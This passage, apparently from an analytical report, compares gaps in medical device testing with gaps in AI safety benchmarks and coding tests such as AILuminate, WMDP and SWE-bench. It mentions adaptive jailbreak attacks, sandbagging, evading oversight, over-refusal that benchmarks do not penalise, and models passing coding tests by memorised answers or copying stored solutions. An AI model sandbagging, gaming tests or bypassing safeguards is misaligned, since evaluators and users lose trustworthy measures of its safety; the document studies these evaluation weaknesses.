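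The reasons for leaving out steep cups were much weaker than those for leaving out ill patients. Testing a tilted cup on a machine puts no one at risk, and a laboratory can repeat the test as exactly as the standard one. The extra test takes more machine time, and testers have to agree on how steep a cup to try, but they could have used surgeons' X-rays to find out which angles occur in practice.

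The American approval process made both omissions easier to overlook. Oximeters and the total hip version of the ASR reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. If nobody tested the older device on ill patients or in a steep position, comparing the new device with it may not reveal a problem under those conditions. The evidence came from records of ordinary care, specifically blood samples for oximeters and repeat operations for the hip.

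A warning can do more about steep cups than about skin tone. A manufacturer can tell surgeons which cup angles to avoid, and better training or instruments can make steep cups rarer, although some will still occur. Patients can't change their skin, so the oximeter has to work for them regardless. The FDA's draft includes a sample warning that skin tone may affect accuracy, particularly when oxygen levels are very low, but a nurse looking at a reading of 92 percent can't work out from it how much to subtract.

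## Which hazards do AI safety tests leave out?

A chatbot can do several kinds of harm, such as helping a fraudster, defaming a politician or encouraging a teenager to stop eating, whereas a pulse oximeter misleads a nurse only by showing the wrong number. Chatbot testers therefore have to choose which harms to look for before they choose users and conditions. MLCommons has published many of the reasons for its choices in the AILuminate benchmark, and has changed some of those choices since the first version.

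### Thirteen hazards, seven tests

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark, from April 2024, had tests for violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The developers judged it unfeasible to test six other categories at that stage: specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. Some of these are hard to judge from a response alone. An annotator can recognise encouragement to murder by reading the response, but to recognise defamation they have to find out whether a claim about a real person is false.

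The developers wrote the prompts by inserting 725 short phrases into 32 templates, which gave 43,090 combinations. For example, a phrase about running an online scam becomes a question about how to do it in one template and a statement that the user once tried it in another.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* describes a benchmark that uses only prompts whose intent is clear. Its example of an unclear prompt is "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which could come from a parent looking for a present or from a predator. Nobody can say which answer is correct without knowing who is asking, so the question would be an invalid test item. But a predator has good reason to sound like a parent, so the benchmark leaves out the requests that a chatbot is most likely to misjudge.

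The developers also wanted each prompt to belong to exactly one category, so that no failure would count twice. They therefore wrote no weapons prompts that mention terrorism, although they note that much of the danger from such weapons comes from terrorists.

One safety test uses only single questions, although its developers acknowledged that most people have conversations with chatbots. A tester can't write the second question in advance because it depends on the first answer, and each conversation soon branches into many possible ones, which are hard to grade automatically. The developers also postponed images, speech and every language except English, calling text-only models a tractable starting point.

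### Grading half a million answers

Thirteen models gave 560,170 responses to the prompts, too many for people to read. Llama Guard, an automatic safety filter built on a Meta language model, flagged 4.8 percent of them as unsafe. Three annotators then checked a sample.

| Llama Guard's verdict | Responses checked | Unsafe according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 660 | 358 (54%) |
| Not unsafe | 660 | 88 (13%) |

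The developers weighted these results by how often Llama Guard gave each verdict and calculated an accuracy of 85.6 percent. By the same weighting, about 15 percent of all responses were unsafe, so a filter that passed everything would have been about as accurate. Llama Guard would have missed about five out of six unsafe responses. These estimates are rough because the developers spread the sample across models and hazards instead of drawing it at random.

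Version 1.0 replaced Llama Guard with a group of models that judge each response jointly. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that the group rarely passes a violating response but raises many false alarms. The false alarms also affect the reference system that sets most of the grades, so they partly cancel out. MLCommons keeps the details secret because a company could otherwise build the same judge into its chatbot and get a perfect score. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the developers of v0.5 had listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on them for version 1.0.

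### What the later versions added

| | Version 0.5 (2024) | Versions since 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories with tests | 7 of 13 | All 12, with elections now part of specialised advice |
| Source of prompts | Templates | Three outside suppliers |
| Languages | English | English, French and limited Chinese |
| Simulated users | Typical, malicious or vulnerable | Malicious or vulnerable, some using simple tricks |
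| Expert attackers | No | No, but a separate draft test uses jailbreaks |
| Conversations | One prompt, one response | One prompt, one response |
| Bias | No | No |

MLCommons added French to its AILuminate tests in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the family of tests has now covered 109 models.

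In the specialised advice category, a response with medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a professional. Annotators have to ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommends a dangerously wrong dose and adds "ask your doctor" therefore does better than one that gives the right dose and no warning. The rule is practical, because an annotator without medical training can reliably spot a disclaimer but can't check a dose. However, it means the test leaves out wrong doses, which are what most people would fear from a chatbot that gives medical advice.

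Lay annotators may also miss signs of danger in conversations about suicide. MLCommons asked psychiatrists at a Stanford laboratory to look for unacceptable responses that an average annotator would overlook. They developed a method for rating how suicidal the user appears and then judging the response in light of that rating. Ghosh and colleagues say a future version may use it.

The benchmark doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals either, so a chatbot that refused every request could earn the top grade. MLCommons accepts that this is possible but considers such a system an outlier. Version 0.5 already contained harmless prompts that could have revealed unnecessary refusals, but the developers lacked the resources to check the answers for them.

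### Does bias need a conversation?

MLCommons' reason for leaving out bias, that it requires repeated interaction, is only partly convincing. A single answer often can't reveal bias. If a chatbot advises a girl to become a nurse, that answer doesn't show what it would have told a boy. But a tester can find out by using two separate prompts that differ only in the child's sex. An MLCommons group has been developing such pairs and compares how positive the two responses sound, though so far the pairs cover only gender stereotypes in English-speaking American settings.

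The scoring rule is therefore the larger obstacle. AILuminate labels each response on its own as violating or not, but this kind of bias is a difference between responses that may each look harmless. A benchmark with one prompt per conversation could test for this bias if it scored the responses to paired prompts together.

### Attackers, other languages and long conversations

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

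Even a test that uses a list of jailbreaks understates what an expert can do, because an expert adapts the prompts. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the French company PRISM Eval used software that repeatedly improved its prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system often failed against another, so a fixed list can make a model look safer than it is by missing that model's particular weaknesses. Adapting the attacks to each model solves that problem, but it means that the test differs from model to model.

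There is less evidence on languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Counting languages exaggerates the gap in use, because the 20 largest account for far more than 20 in every 7,000 speakers. But the Forum adds that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a few widely used ones, which is a good reason to expect a higher failure rate in the untested languages.

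Safety tests in other languages need more than translated English prompts. For Hindi, the main prompt suppliers relied partly on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture. MLCommons therefore also had an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, journalists and psychologists. A newer project covers languages such as Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, and adapts the hazard categories to each region. This should make the prompts more realistic, but a grade in Korean will no longer mean quite the same as one in English.

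Long conversations are risky even if a chatbot's safeguards never weaken. Suppose a user in crisis keeps asking for harmful encouragement, and each response has an independent 0.5 percent chance of giving it. Over 100 exchanges, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39 percent

The real risk may be higher, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

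In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues show that testing longer exchanges is feasible. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had a language model score them. The models avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1 percent of evaluations, and in only 16.3 percent of those about learning and developing skills. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart in avoiding harm. Comparing these figures with AILuminate scores would not isolate the effect of conversation length, because ImpactBench tests for different behaviour, including failure to support a user's own learning. The scoring model also disagreed with the majority of human experts in about one in six of the cases they reviewed.

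### OpenAI's five criteria

AI companies make their own lists of the dangers to assess before they release a model. The original version of OpenAI's list, the 2023 Preparedness Framework, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the list to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

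To be on OpenAI's new list, a risk had to be plausible, measurable and severe, with "severe" meaning roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to go beyond what people could do without advanced AI, and its harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

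One reason to leave persuasion out of safety tests is that any threshold for "dangerous" persuasion would be close to a guess. Researchers can ask people about their opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot, but a shift of a few points in an experiment is weak evidence of whether the same model could swing an election.

Limits on use and investigations of misuse take effect only after release, while a tracked category requires testing beforehand. The criterion of immediate or irreversible harm also makes persuasion in particular less likely to qualify for tracking, since propaganda tends to act slowly and through many small effects, even though slowness doesn't make a harm less serious.

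A danger can stay off the list because nobody has funded the research that would make it measurable, as with NHTSA's demand for an objective test procedure. OpenAI partly addressed this with a second list, of "research categories", for dangers that did not yet meet all the criteria. It included nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

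### The European list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four named systemic risks and are expected to look for others.

| Danger | AILuminate | OpenAI, April 2025 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Tracked | Named |
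| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tested | Research category | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tested, under non-violent crimes | Tracked | Named |
| Manipulation of many people | Not tested | Dropped | Named |
| Loss of control over AI | Not tested | Self-improvement tracked, most other aspects research categories | Named |
| Hate, defamation, self-harm | Tested | Not tracked | Not among the four |

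OpenAI signed the Code a few months after removing persuasion from its own list, and so took on a duty to assess manipulation. The documents' different purposes help explain the disagreement. OpenAI wanted thresholds at which it would hold back a model or add safeguards, which require a measurement. The Code lists risks for companies to consider, and they can do that with weaker evidence.

AILuminate's weapons test checks whether a chatbot will help when asked in a single prompt, whereas OpenAI and the Code are concerned with how much a model could help a determined person. A chatbot that refuses the prompt may still have dangerous abilities.

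### Counting 194,955 questions

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Testers had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well six popular benchmarks cover the European risks. The benchmarks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects; BBQ, a test of social bias; TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common falsehoods; CommonsenseQA; Big Bench Hard; and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers drew up a taxonomy from the Code with 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and 9 tendencies, such as making things up. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand. Of three language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts' labels, so the researchers used it to label all 194,955 questions.

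Five of the 22 categories got no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between them. The researchers then decided which categories contribute to each of the Code's four risks and added up the questions for each risk. The last column of the table shows how many of those questions concern the most directly relevant abilities.

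| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Directly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

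The 88.2 percent for manipulation is misleading. Almost all of it comes from questions about factual accuracy and bias, but getting a history question wrong isn't manipulation. A question with two relevant labels also counts twice. By the narrower count, fewer than 1 in 300 questions concern manipulation, so this risk is nearly as neglected as the others. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control carry the label "misalignment with human intent", but Prandi and colleagues found that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

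The study's totals are also too high. It counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, which has fewer than 16,000 of its own. The larger number matches MMLU's standard download, which includes 99,842 practice questions from older datasets. Developers don't use these practice questions for scoring, so about half of the questions in the study are not test questions. Removing them would change the percentages, but the empty categories would still be empty.

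The small counts are less certain than they look. The experts' sample had only about a 5 percent chance of including any of the 17 questions on weapons, so the comparison with experts shows almost nothing about how well Gemini recognises such questions. MMLU has entire subjects on virology and computer security, and a judge with a broader definition would have found more. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026, also audits benchmarks prompt by prompt to find out which capabilities they measure.

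The choice of benchmarks matters most. Prandi and colleagues' own survey lists tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the six benchmarks leave these out. They also leave out all tests in which a model works as an agent on a computer, where one task may take hours and reveal more about autonomy than a thousand exam questions. The researchers reply that they wanted to examine the evidence companies commonly publish, and that outsiders can't hold a company to account on the basis of confidential tests. That is fair, but it leaves open whether companies test for loss of control in other ways. The study shows only that a company can't prove it has assessed this risk by publishing its scores on six well-known benchmarks that weren't designed for that purpose.

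### Questions too dangerous to publish

An accurate test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would contain some of the knowledge needed to build one. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from 2024, therefore tests related knowledge, using more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its developers aimed to cover knowledge that precedes or is closely related to the dangerous knowledge, and removed questions they considered too sensitive to release.

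A low score on WMDP is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that doesn't know the basics probably can't help with the harder steps, so a low score is reassuring unless the model is hiding what it knows. A high score is ambiguous, because a harmless model that had learned a lot of virology would also get one. WMDP was therefore better suited to checking whether researchers had removed a field of knowledge from a model, which was one of its original purposes, than to measuring how dangerous a capable model is.

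AILuminate's developers made a similar compromise in version 0.5 by leaving specialist terms out of the prompts so that they could publish every prompt. They admitted that this made the prompts less effective. For example, a chatbot may well refuse a request for "a bomb" but answer one that names a particular compound.

Later versions of the MLCommons benchmark rely more on secrecy. MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden, mainly so that developers can't train their models on them. It also withholds the attacks used in its jailbreak test, to avoid helping criminals. Secret items can be as specific as the danger requires, but outsiders have to trust the testers about which hard cases are included. Nobody outside MLCommons can repeat the official AILuminate test, whereas any laboratory with the right equipment can repeat a Euro NCAP test from the published protocol. Independent auditors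 with access to the prompts could check the coverage without publishing anything.

### When no score is better than a bad one

Some hazards may be impossible to score. Ghosh and colleagues class the environmental impact of AI as "untestable". Loss of control is arguably close to untestable too, because the worrying behaviour might appear only in a model that has real power and believes nobody is watching.

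The best argument for leaving such hazards out is that an unreliable score does more harm than no score. For example, *Bench-2-CoP* assigns 844 questions to loss of control. If a company reported that its model answered 95 percent of them correctly, a hurried regulator might take that as evidence that the model will stay under control, but the score would mostly reflect the model's knowledge of moral philosophy. Even AILuminate, whose questions match its hazards much better, has error bands that can span more than one grade.

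This is a sound argument against giving a score, but it doesn't justify taking the hazard off the list. Version 0.5 named the six categories it did not test, so readers could see that privacy and defamation were missing. OpenAI's research categories did something similar for autonomy, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from both lists. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators accept other kinds of evidence alongside benchmarks, such as attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour and monitoring of models in use. For a hazard like loss of control, a safety report could describe that evidence and leave the score blank.

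## How much does removing difficult or disputed items change a score?

Test developers rarely leave a score blank. When they doubt some of the items in a test, they usually remove them and score the rest. The effect depends on how many items they remove and how well a system does on them:

change in score = share of items removed × (score on kept items − score on removed items)

Suppose a system scores 40 percent on a disputed tenth of the items and 90 percent on the rest, for 85 percent overall. Removing the disputed items raises its score by 5 points (0.1 × the 50-point gap). The score would rise by the same amount whether those items were unanswerable or merely hard, so the size of the change can't show whether the test has improved.

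### Easy patients and healthy controls

A diagnostic test is easiest to evaluate on people whose condition is already certain. A researcher can test patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers, then count the correct results. But doctors order the test for people who might be ill, many of whom have early disease or a different condition that resembles it. Researchers call the resulting error in measured accuracy spectrum bias, because the study covers only part of the spectrum of patients.

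Suppose a blood test detects 95 percent of advanced cases and 60 percent of early ones. In a clinic that sees equal numbers of both, it detects 77.5 percent, but a study of advanced cases alone would report 95 percent. A study that uses healthy volunteers similarly understates false alarms, since they are less likely to set off the test than people with a related illness.

Researchers often compare studies using the diagnostic odds ratio. They divide the number of ill people who test positive by the number of ill people who test negative, do the same for people without the disease, and divide the first result by the second. A test that detects 80 percent of cases and gives false alarms in 10 percent of other people has a ratio of 4 / (1/9), or 36. If studies with a certain flaw report higher ratios than sound studies of the same test, the flaw probably inflates the measured accuracy.

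In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) compared results across 184 studies of 218 tests. They concluded that flawed studies may overestimate accuracy, particularly if the patients are unrepresentative or if researchers confirm the diagnosis by different methods in different patients. Using different methods roughly doubled the odds ratio.

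Researchers repeated the exercise in 2006 with 487 other studies. The last column of the table applies their results to the test above, assuming its false alarm rate stays at 10 percent.

| How the study chose patients or data | Odds ratio relative to sounder studies | 95% confidence interval | Apparent detection rate (really 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 | 0.6 to 37 | 95% |
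| Data collected retrospectively | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 86% |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 86% |
| Patients already referred for the test | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 67% |

The figure of 4.9 is very uncertain. Only five studies used that design, and they covered two tests, one of which showed a severe overestimate and the other a much smaller one. The effect of not enrolling patients consecutively is borderline, and the 1999 study found no effect on average. One explanation is that some researchers raise the measured accuracy by leaving out complicated cases, while others lower it by leaving out obvious ones because the confirming test is expensive or invasive.

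The 2006 study could not measure the effect of dropping patients after enrollment, which is the closest medical equivalent of deleting items from a benchmark. Fewer than half of the studies it examined reported how many patients had dropped out or had uninterpretable results.

### Why reviewers ask about exclusions

Reviewers who combine the results of diagnostic studies often use a checklist called *QUADAS-2* to judge how far they can trust each one. To assess how patients were chosen, they check whether the study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided comparing known patients with a separate control group, and "avoided inappropriate exclusions". If the answer to any of these is no, the study may be biased.

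The checklist's developers are most concerned about studies that exclude patients who are difficult to diagnose, which can overestimate a test's accuracy. They had seen this in a review of anti-CCP antibodies, a blood marker for rheumatoid arthritis. The test detected a larger share of cases in studies that enrolled only patients with a confirmed diagnosis than in studies of patients whom doctors only suspected of having the disease. The developers also warn that a study can underestimate a test's accuracy if it leaves out people with obvious warning signs, who may be easier to diagnose.

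The checklist has no general rule for when an exclusion is inappropriate, so reviewers have to write guidance for each review. A study can reasonably leave out people who would never get the test in practice. For example, a study of a scanner can exclude patients with metal implants if hospitals don't scan them either, but it shouldn't exclude patients because their scans are hard to read.

The checklist's developers published a revision in February 2026. The University of Bristol says reviewers now describe an ideal trial of the test before they assess any study. They can then compare a study's exclusions with that ideal. They also judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole, according to the abstract of *Quadas-3* (2026). This helps when a study reports one figure for all patients and a better one for those with clear results.

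### Rebuilding ImageNet

AI researchers first measured the effect of such choices carefully in image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the standard test for programs that recognise objects for most of the 2010s. Its creators collected photographs from the web and showed them to paid online workers, who picked the ones that matched a label such as "throne". ImageNet included a photograph only if a convincing majority of workers picked it. This removed wrong labels, but it could also remove a photograph of a real throne taken from an odd angle.

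Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process used to build ImageNet as exactly as they could. They collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave workers nearly the same task, and tested dozens of existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model on the original test dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

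The researchers also built two easier versions from the same pool of photographs. They checked all three by hand and removed images with wrong labels, so the versions differ mainly in how many workers had picked each image.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's level of agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
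| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

Requiring stronger agreement raised the average score by 14 points, although the models were the same and all the labels were correct. That increase is about equal to the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding the oldest ones.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. The model in 21st place on the original test was also 21st on the new one, and the same two models were at the bottom of both. Either test would have worked for choosing between models, but an estimate of how often a model would be wrong could have been off by more than ten points.

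### A correction for noisy votes

Recht and colleagues matched the new test to the original for agreement among workers, so the two should have been about equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the match failed because only about ten workers had judged each image and chance affected the results.

Suppose eight of ten workers pick a certain photograph. If it comes from the unfiltered web pool, where most candidates are poor, a larger group would probably pick it less often. If it comes from ImageNet, where most images have already passed a similar vote, a larger group would probably pick it more often. A new test built by pairing web photographs with ImageNet photographs that got the same vote is therefore harder than it looks. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and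 keeping those that land heads every time, which look two-headed until you flip them again.

In a simple model of the process, a new test based on *n* votes per image is a mixture of images like those in the original and images like those in the raw pool. With the values that the researchers use as an illustration,

share that resembles the original = *n* / (*n* + 4)

With ten votes, 71 percent of the new images resemble the original ones. With 40 votes, the share would be 91 percent.

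The researchers then had 40 workers judge each image. On average, workers picked the original images 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent of the time, so the new test was harder. After correcting for the chance effects, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5 points.

The correction doesn't weaken the finding that accuracy depends on agreement. It attributes most of the drop to people agreeing less often on the new images. It also shows that any filter based on a few votes will discard some good items and keep some bad ones by chance.

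### Images that people recognise at a glance

Workers may disagree about an image because it is ambiguous, badly labelled or hard to see, so their agreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how long people need to see an object to recognise it.

The researchers showed volunteers photographs of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed at once by a pattern that interrupts visual processing. The volunteers then chose the object's name from a list of 50. The researchers defined an image's difficulty as the shortest viewing time at which at least half of the viewers named the object correctly. After removing some images with errors, they had about 200,000 answers for 4,771 photographs. Half of the original photographs came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a newer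 test whose makers had asked people to photograph objects at home to avoid the usual biases.

Both tests contained few hard images, and nearly 90 percent of measured performance came from easy ones. Most models did much worse on the hard images. People in a supervised laboratory recognised even the hardest images almost perfectly when given ten seconds, so the models' lower scores can't be explained by the images being unrecognisable.

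Mayo and colleagues warn that quick labelling by consensus is likely to remove hard examples. This is plausible, but they measured the images in finished tests, not the ones labellers had rejected. ObjectNet had much the same mix of difficulty as ImageNet despite its different origin, so hard images may also be scarce because most people take fairly clear photographs. The researchers also cropped every picture around the object, so their measure excludes the difficulty of finding it in a cluttered room.

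### SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests have a different problem, because a correct solution can still fail. SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair. Its solution passes if it satisfies hidden checks, most of them written by the programmers who made the original repair. In one problem, the checks required a warning message with specific wording that the report didn't mention.

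For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three developers assigned to each. They judged 38.3 percent of the descriptions too vague and found that 61.1 percent of the problems had checks that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed every problem in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw, 68.3 percent of the total, and kept 500 of the rest.

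Discarding a problem whenever one reviewer objects is a strict standard. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer spots 70 percent of real flaws and wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound problems. If one objection is enough, three reviewers catch 97 percent of the flawed problems but also discard 27 percent of the sound ones. If two are required, they catch 78 percent of the flawed problems and discard 3 percent of the sound ones. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off and called its own filter probably "overzealous".

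The filter removed long problems far more often than short ones. OpenAI kept as many of the long problems as it could and chose the rest of the 500 at random, so we can roughly estimate from its figures how many of each kind passed the filter.

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Problems reviewed | Problems that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour | about 1,322 | about 494 | 37% |
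| More than an hour | about 377 | 45 | 12% |

Problems that needed more than an hour fell from 22 percent of the original set to 9 percent of the new one. Only three of the 500 problems needed more than four hours. A large repair usually comes with more checks, which gives more chances for one of them to be unfair, so the drop doesn't prove that OpenAI removed good problems because they were hard.

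### How many good problems did the filter remove?

OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent on the filtered version. By the formula at the start of this section, it must have solved about 8 percent of the removed problems:

33.2 − (33.2 − 16) / 0.683 = 8

If the sound problems that OpenAI removed were as easy for GPT-4o as the ones OpenAI kept, they made up about a quarter of the removed problems. If they were harder, the share was larger. The estimate is rough because the 16 percent also covers problems that nobody reviewed, and because the model may have passed some flawed problems by luck or from memory.

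OpenAI checked this more directly by comparing models' success rates on problems of similar length before and after filtering. The rates rose within the length categories, most clearly in the two shortest, which had the most data. If the filter had only made the test easier by changing the mix of lengths, these rates should have stayed the same, so the rise is good evidence that it removed many impossible problems. But it may also have removed solvable problems that were harder than others in their category.

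The remaining problems were also more clearly specified than ordinary work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that engineers often have to use experience to work out what a vague request means. A vague description makes an item unfair if a fixed set of hidden checks decides the result, but vague requests are among the hard cases a programming assistant faces in use.

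### A ceiling near 84 percent

Many flawed problems remained in the set even after a strict filter. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole set was flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit, which found more flaws. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. In most of these, the checks required a detail that the description didn't give, such as a particular name for a new function. In others, the checks tested for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the checks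 also covered two other faults that the original programmers had repaired at the same time.

If all 82 problems were impossible, a model that relied only on its skill could solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6 percent. This limit helps explain why the best reported score at the time, 80.9 percent, had risen by only 6 points in six months. The limit is approximate, because OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes guess what the checks require.

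Models can also solve flawed problems from memory, because the problems and their fixes are public and end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly request. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting had appeared in a particular version of the software. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed problems, memory raised the highest score the model could get from 83.6 to 89.8 percent.

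OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the repairs or descriptions in detail, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Flawed problems that a model can solve only by recalling the answer skew comparisons in favor of models that have seen it. Problems that no model can solve don't have this effect, because they lower every score equally.

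Removing the 82 flawed problems would have changed the scores substantially. A model with 80.9 percent on the full set would have scored about 97 percent on the remaining 418 if it had solved none of the flawed ones, and about 89 percent if it had solved 31 of them. But the audit covered only problems that a model had often failed, so it would have missed problems whose checks were weak enough to pass wrong solutions. A developer who looks for flaws only among failures will find reasons to raise a score but hardly any to lower it.

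### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. The public version of SWE-bench Pro has 731 problems in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on that version rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers who reviewed the same 286 counted 249.

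This audit looked for checks that were too strict and for checks so weak that they let incomplete solutions pass. Many were again too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one case in which the description specified one space but the hidden check required two. The engineers found that weak checks were the main fault in 9.4 percent of all the problems, while the agents put that share at 4.1 percent.

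Models appear to have passed some of the broken problems. If 30 percent of the problems were broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and no others would have scored 70 percent. A model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak checks, good guesses or knowledge of the answers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June after finding that some models had copied the solution from the project's stored history. When it replaced the test with Datacurve's DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

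Stricter voting on ImageNet barely changed the order of the models, probably because unusual photographs are hard for all of them. Copying helps only the models that do it, so a flaw that allows copying can distort a ranking as well as a score. Some of the change may also come from other differences between the two coding tests.

OpenAI has not recommended a successor to SWE-bench Pro, but it wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing. The SWE-bench team has released two other tests. In CodeClash, from November 2025, models work toward a goal instead of completing a set task, and in ProgramBench, from May 2026, they write software from scratch. Another option is human grading, which OpenAI already uses for GDPval, a test whose tasks experts write privately. A trained reviewer can accept a good solution that uses an unexpected function name, but this costs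 far more than an automatic check.

### How to tell an invalid item from a disputed one

Removing invalid items makes a test more accurate, even if every score rises, but removing valid items that are hard or disputed inflates the scores. Both kinds of item cause disagreement, so to tell them apart, a test developer has to ask whether competent people reach the same answer once they have enough time and information, and whether the scoring rule accepts that answer.

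The viewing experiments tested whether a photograph was hard or invalid by giving people ten seconds to look at it. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its agents the project's full code, because a programmer can often resolve a vague request by looking at how the surrounding code works. A problem was hard but fair if the code resolved the ambiguity, and invalid if nothing in the code pointed to what the checks required. A test developer could also ask several engineers to solve a doubtful problem independently. If the checks reject solutions that the other engineers consider correct, the checks are at fault.

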